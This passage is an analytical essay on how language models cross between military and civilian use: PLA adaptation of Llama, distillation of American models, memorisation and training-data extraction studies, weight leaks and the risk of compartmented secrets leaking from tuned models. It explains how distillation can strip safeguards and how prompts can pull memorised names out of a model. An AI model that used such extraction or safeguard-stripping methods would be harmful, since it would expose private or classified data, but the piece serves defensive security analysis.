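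Open weights let militaries adapt a model with far less computing than training one requires. Meta trained the original 13-billion-parameter Llama on about a trillion tokens. If each of the 100,000 records used by Chinese military researchers ran to 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about a 20,000th of the computing Meta used. Cheung reports that the researchers also used LoRA, which further reduces the resources needed. Adapting open weights requires no account with the supplier, so the supplier has no queries to monitor.

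Llama's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban. Meta called the Chinese army's use of the model unauthorised, and within days announced that American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, could use Llama.

Other Chinese researchers tried Llama in narrower roles. At the state aircraft maker AVIC, a team used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the rapid adjustments. In one simulation, which the researchers wrote themselves, the combination raised the jamming program's reward score by 25 to 31 per cent. This is weak evidence of how it would perform against a real enemy radar.

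### What the Chinese military asked for in 2026

By 2026 the Chinese military could choose from several good Chinese models. Two US House committees began an inquiry in April (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026) and examined the Chinese military's purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises their findings. In January the military sought servers for a command system that would support both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it asked for four Chinese model families that could run on an internal network without internet access. In July it specified DeepSeek for a training range where personnel would practise "intelligent attack" on computer systems, and DeepSeek or Qwen for help with medical records.

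A purchase notice records what a buyer wants and does not prove that anyone delivered it. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu, a Beijing AI company. The committees had "moderate confidence" that these visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed, so this evidence of spillover through people is much weaker than the purchasing records.

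Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and Chinese military command posts may therefore use the same family of models, with the same inherited weaknesses.

Chinese military researchers have also used distillation, training Chinese models on the answers of American models whose weights they cannot download. Reuters found this in a review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. Reuters describes the code as sensitive. If so, the unit disclosed sensitive military information to an American company.

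Safeguards can disappear in distillation, which trains a new model on an original model's answers to a set of questions. If all the questions are about code, the original model has nothing to refuse, so its answers contain no refusals for the new model to learn from. The answers do contain the original's mistakes, and the new model may learn those. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's protections.

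Some of the papers concern image-recognition models that researchers shrank to fit on drones, and have little to do with language models. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, told Reuters that distillation moves selected capabilities into a cheaper system that its owner controls, but does not provide independence from the leading models. In November Reuters extended its review to more than 300 documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The evidence that civilian capabilities reach Chinese military researchers is therefore strong. Much less is known about whether the resulting models work well or have changed any operation.

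### A chatbot on a drone maker's social network

Military technologies such as satellite navigation reached civilians after armies had paid for them. Language models have mostly moved from civilian to military use, but arms makers also offer them to the public.

Baykar and the T3 Foundation launched a social network with T3 AI built in. Turkish Minute reported that it soon topped the social-networking category in Apple's Turkish app store, ahead of Telegram and Facebook. Users got an ad-free service and an assistant designed for Turkish. They may also have gained some protection from foreign governments, if the company keeps its data in Türkiye.

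The same arrangement makes it easier for Turkish authorities to demand the data. A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot can see who knows whom and what people ask when they are ill, in debt or angry with the government. Nobody has published evidence that Baykar or the foundation passed users' messages to the state. The risk exists because Baykar depends on governments as customers, and a published record of official data requests would help users judge it.

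Political influence is easier to test from outside. The project's supporters included SETA, a pro-government research institute. A tester could ask T3 AI about a corruption allegation against an opposition mayor, repeat the question with only the mayor's party changed, and compare the answers over many runs. During the 2025 trial, other people could see the chatbot's replies. If it returns as a private chat, slanted answers will be much harder for outsiders to notice.

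### Defence tools in a bank or a hospital

Lockheed Martin says that the tools from its subsidiary Astris AI record where data and models came from. Such records help businesses that have to explain their decisions. A bank, for example, could show an examiner which model version and documents it used when it rejected a loan.

Civilian companies, as well as arms makers, can supply secure hosting. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run a commercial company's AI cloud for US intelligence agencies inside data centres approved for secret work.

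Defaults that suit an arms factory may be dangerous elsewhere. On a classified network, it is safest to deny access when a permission is unclear, but in an emergency department this could kill an unconscious patient whose doctor cannot see their allergy records. Hospitals therefore often let staff override the restriction in an emergency, and someone reviews the override afterwards. Keeping logs poses a similar problem. Leak investigators want every question and answer kept for years, but a hospital that does this creates a second store of confidential medical information, and European privacy law limits how long it may keep personal data.

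Lessons from customers can also return to the arms maker. Adam Broecker, chairman of Lockheed Martin's subsidiary Astris, said that what Astris learns from its customers will shape the AI tools Lockheed Martin uses in future. That may mean only better software, but a hospital should still ask whether those lessons include its staff's questions or any patient data.

These risks are plausible, but there is little evidence for or against them. Until a named bank or hospital publishes its experience, outsiders cannot tell whether the tools' military origin helps or harms patients and borrowers.

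### How a model comes to recite its training text

Data can also cross between military and civilian use because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text and reproduce them. If a passage appears often in that text, a model can predict it best by effectively storing it.

The usual test is to take 100 tokens from the training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the chance that it produces all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent, but someone who prompts the model 1,000 times would still have a 99 per cent chance of getting the passage at least once, although they would have to recognise it among hundreds of wrong versions.

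Commercial models can memorise whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the first Harry Potter book they could recover almost word for word.

| Model | Share of the book recovered (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models by risk. They tried to recover text from eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less.

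Harry Potter is an extreme case, probably because the web contains so many copies and quotations. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sequences in their training text, depending on the model and the method. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises research in which memorisation rose with model size, the number of times a sequence was repeated in the training text and the amount of surrounding text in the prompt.

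Hospital records are a closer parallel to classified reports than famous texts are, because neither is widely known. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The models learned to write follow-up plans, and the names the researchers looked for appeared in the input text but not in the plans. The researchers then gave each model the words before a name and checked whether it supplied the name.

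In the simplest test, a tuned Llama model with a billion parameters supplied one name. When the researchers added the first letter as a hint, it supplied 15 different names a total of 91 times. But the original model, which had never been tuned on the records, also supplied 15 different names, a total of 25 times, presumably by guessing common ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that reproducing a training passage proves memorisation only if the model does better on it than on similar text it was not trained on.

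A looser count accepted any name from the records. By that count, tuning raised the number of different names produced from 558 to 1,236 in a three-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 1,002 to 310 in an eight-billion-parameter one. How often a name appeared in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the smallest model produced it. An agency therefore could not rely on deleting duplicates and would need to test each tuned model.

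Findings on LoRA also conflict. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports near-zero memorisation with LoRA and considerably more with full fine-tuning. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that LoRA did not prevent memorisation in models trained for 20 passes on a set of names paired with identity numbers. The training data may explain the difference, since a list of names and numbers gives a model little to learn except the pairs. Szep and colleagues also used a form of LoRA, and some of their models still leaked.

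### Models and the need to know

For an intelligence agency, the person most likely to extract a secret from a model may be one of its own analysts. Szep and colleagues assume an attacker who already has part of the record, such as an anonymised version, and an analyst with a censored report is in the same position. The words before a blacked-out name make a good prompt, and a model tuned on the uncensored report might supply the name.

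Agencies normally prevent such discoveries by dividing secrets into compartments. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company. He gives the example of an Iraq analyst who should not see agents' reports on Chinese weapons. A single model trained on both subjects could tell her about either, because nobody can attach a permission to one fact inside a model's weights.

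The usual remedy is to keep secrets out of the weights and give the model access to them only through searches limited by each user's permissions, as in Palantir's software. The agency stores its reports in separate libraries, so a search on the analyst's question about Chinese weapons returns no secret documents because the libraries she can access contain none. If the system deletes each session afterwards, the model retains nothing from it.

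This is only as reliable as the permissions. If a clerk files a report in the wrong library, the software will give it to the wrong people. The model may also combine several permitted facts into a conclusion that the agency would have classified more highly. Both problems also occur in paper archives, but a model can combine documents much faster than a person can.

An agency that insists on tuning a model on secrets could make one version for each compartment, but an analyst may be cleared for several. Ten compartments give 1,023 possible combinations, far too many to train and test separately. The agency could instead keep a small LoRA file for each compartment and load only those the analyst may use. As with merged models, it would then have to test how the files behave together.

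German mentions reported talks at the Pentagon about training models on secret data, which drew immediate criticism. Vincent reports that by September officials were describing early deployments of leading models tuned for military use, though such tuning need not involve secret data. No public case shows a tuned model leaking classified text, but an agency would have good reason to keep such a leak quiet, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

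### Stealing weights and copying by query

A thief who takes the weights of a tuned model leaves the permissions and logs behind, because these are part of the software around the model. The thief can question the model as often as necessary without anyone noticing. The larger version of MAIN, at about 140 gigabytes, would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A LoRA file with the secret additions would be far smaller, and a thief could combine it with a base model from the internet.

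Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights by the end of 2025, but people with legitimate access have leaked them. Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone posted it online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. A ministry should therefore worry about leaks by contractors and partners as well as theft by outsiders.

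Distillation copies a model's abilities from its outputs, without taking the model file. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary busy user might have. China rejects the American accusations and says that American companies do similar things. Its military also sees the threat to its own models, and in January researchers at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to protect models from being copied through queries.

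The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes both legal and illegal acquisition. The two methods in its headline are chip smuggling and distillation, which means copying a model by querying it. Neither requires stolen weights. For now, there are far more documented cases of distillation than of weight theft, but theft would be worse for a model that holds secrets.

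### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the personal data inside commercial models is itself a military risk. They criticise debates about AI and weapons for concentrating on whether models could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, and information about people is the most useful input for those tasks.

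They argue that an enemy could use a commercial model to identify and locate people. Companies train models on personal information that they collect from the web or buy from data brokers. Attackers can extract some of it by questioning the finished models, and no known method reliably prevents this. Limits on training computation or on publishing weights would not help, because the enemy needs only ordinary access. They recommend that governments treat personal data in training sets as a security matter, extend limits on selling such data to cover models trained on it, and consider separating military models from commercial ones.

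Their main examples of deadly targeting are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these systems is a general-purpose model. The examples show how dangerous personal data can be in a targeting system, but not that an army extracted such data from a commercial chatbot.

An enemy also has better sources of personal data than a language model's training. A private person's address may appear only once in a training set, and that record may be years old, while a data broker can sell a current address along with the movements of the person's phone. The measured extraction rates suggest that a model would be a poor way to look up ordinary people. *Mind the Gap* gives the stronger example of smart glasses that recognise a stranger's face, find web pages about them and use a language model to work out their name and job. But the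 model in that example reads fresh search results, so removing personal data from its training set would not prevent this.

Khlaaf and colleagues go too far when they call discussion of publishing weights "futile" on the grounds that attackers can extract models by querying them. In one of the papers they cite, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20, but an attacker would need all the other layers to run either model.

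They are more convincing about faults that pass from civilian data to military models. They cite research by Carlini and colleagues, who calculated that they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of two large collections of web images by spending $60 on expired web addresses that the collections still pointed to. A military customer that starts from a commercial model usually cannot trace the model's training text well enough to rule out such tampering. Training a separate military model would give the customer more control over the sources but, as the three authors concede, that model would still make mistakes and could still leak.

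Nobody has documented an army choosing a target with personal details that a commercial language model had memorised. Ordinary privacy is therefore a stronger reason than this military danger to remove personal data from training sets. Weapons buyers already demand records of what went into metal and wiring, and they have the same reason to demand them for a model before connecting it to weapons, even without a past disaster.

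### Whether good practice travels too

Good habits can spread as well as faults. Aviation is a fair test because armies and airlines have long shared manufacturers and pilots. In 1935 a prototype of the B-17 bomber crashed because its crew had left the controls locked. Army pilots responded with written checklists, which airlines also adopted. After a NASA workshop in 1979, airlines began to train crews to challenge a captain's mistakes, and air forces later introduced similar training. American regulators made both practices compulsory for airlines, so their use did not depend on each company's goodwill.

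In the same industry, Boeing adapted MCAS, flight-control software first developed for a military tanker, for the 737 MAX airliner without the safeguards that had made it tolerable. The software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to The Wall Street Journal in 2019, the tanker's version used more than one sensor and had limited power to move the nose. The airliner's version acted on a single sensor and had more power.

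A hospital that buys defence AI tools could lose safeguards the same way if, for example, the supplier removes a second approval step because civilian customers find it slow. The hospital can ask which checks the military version has and why any are missing from the civilian one. It can also compare error rates before and after installing the tools and publish the results. Lockheed Martin's announcement includes no such figures for Astris. Without them, "defense-grade" describes the tools' origin but doesn't show whether they make patients safer.
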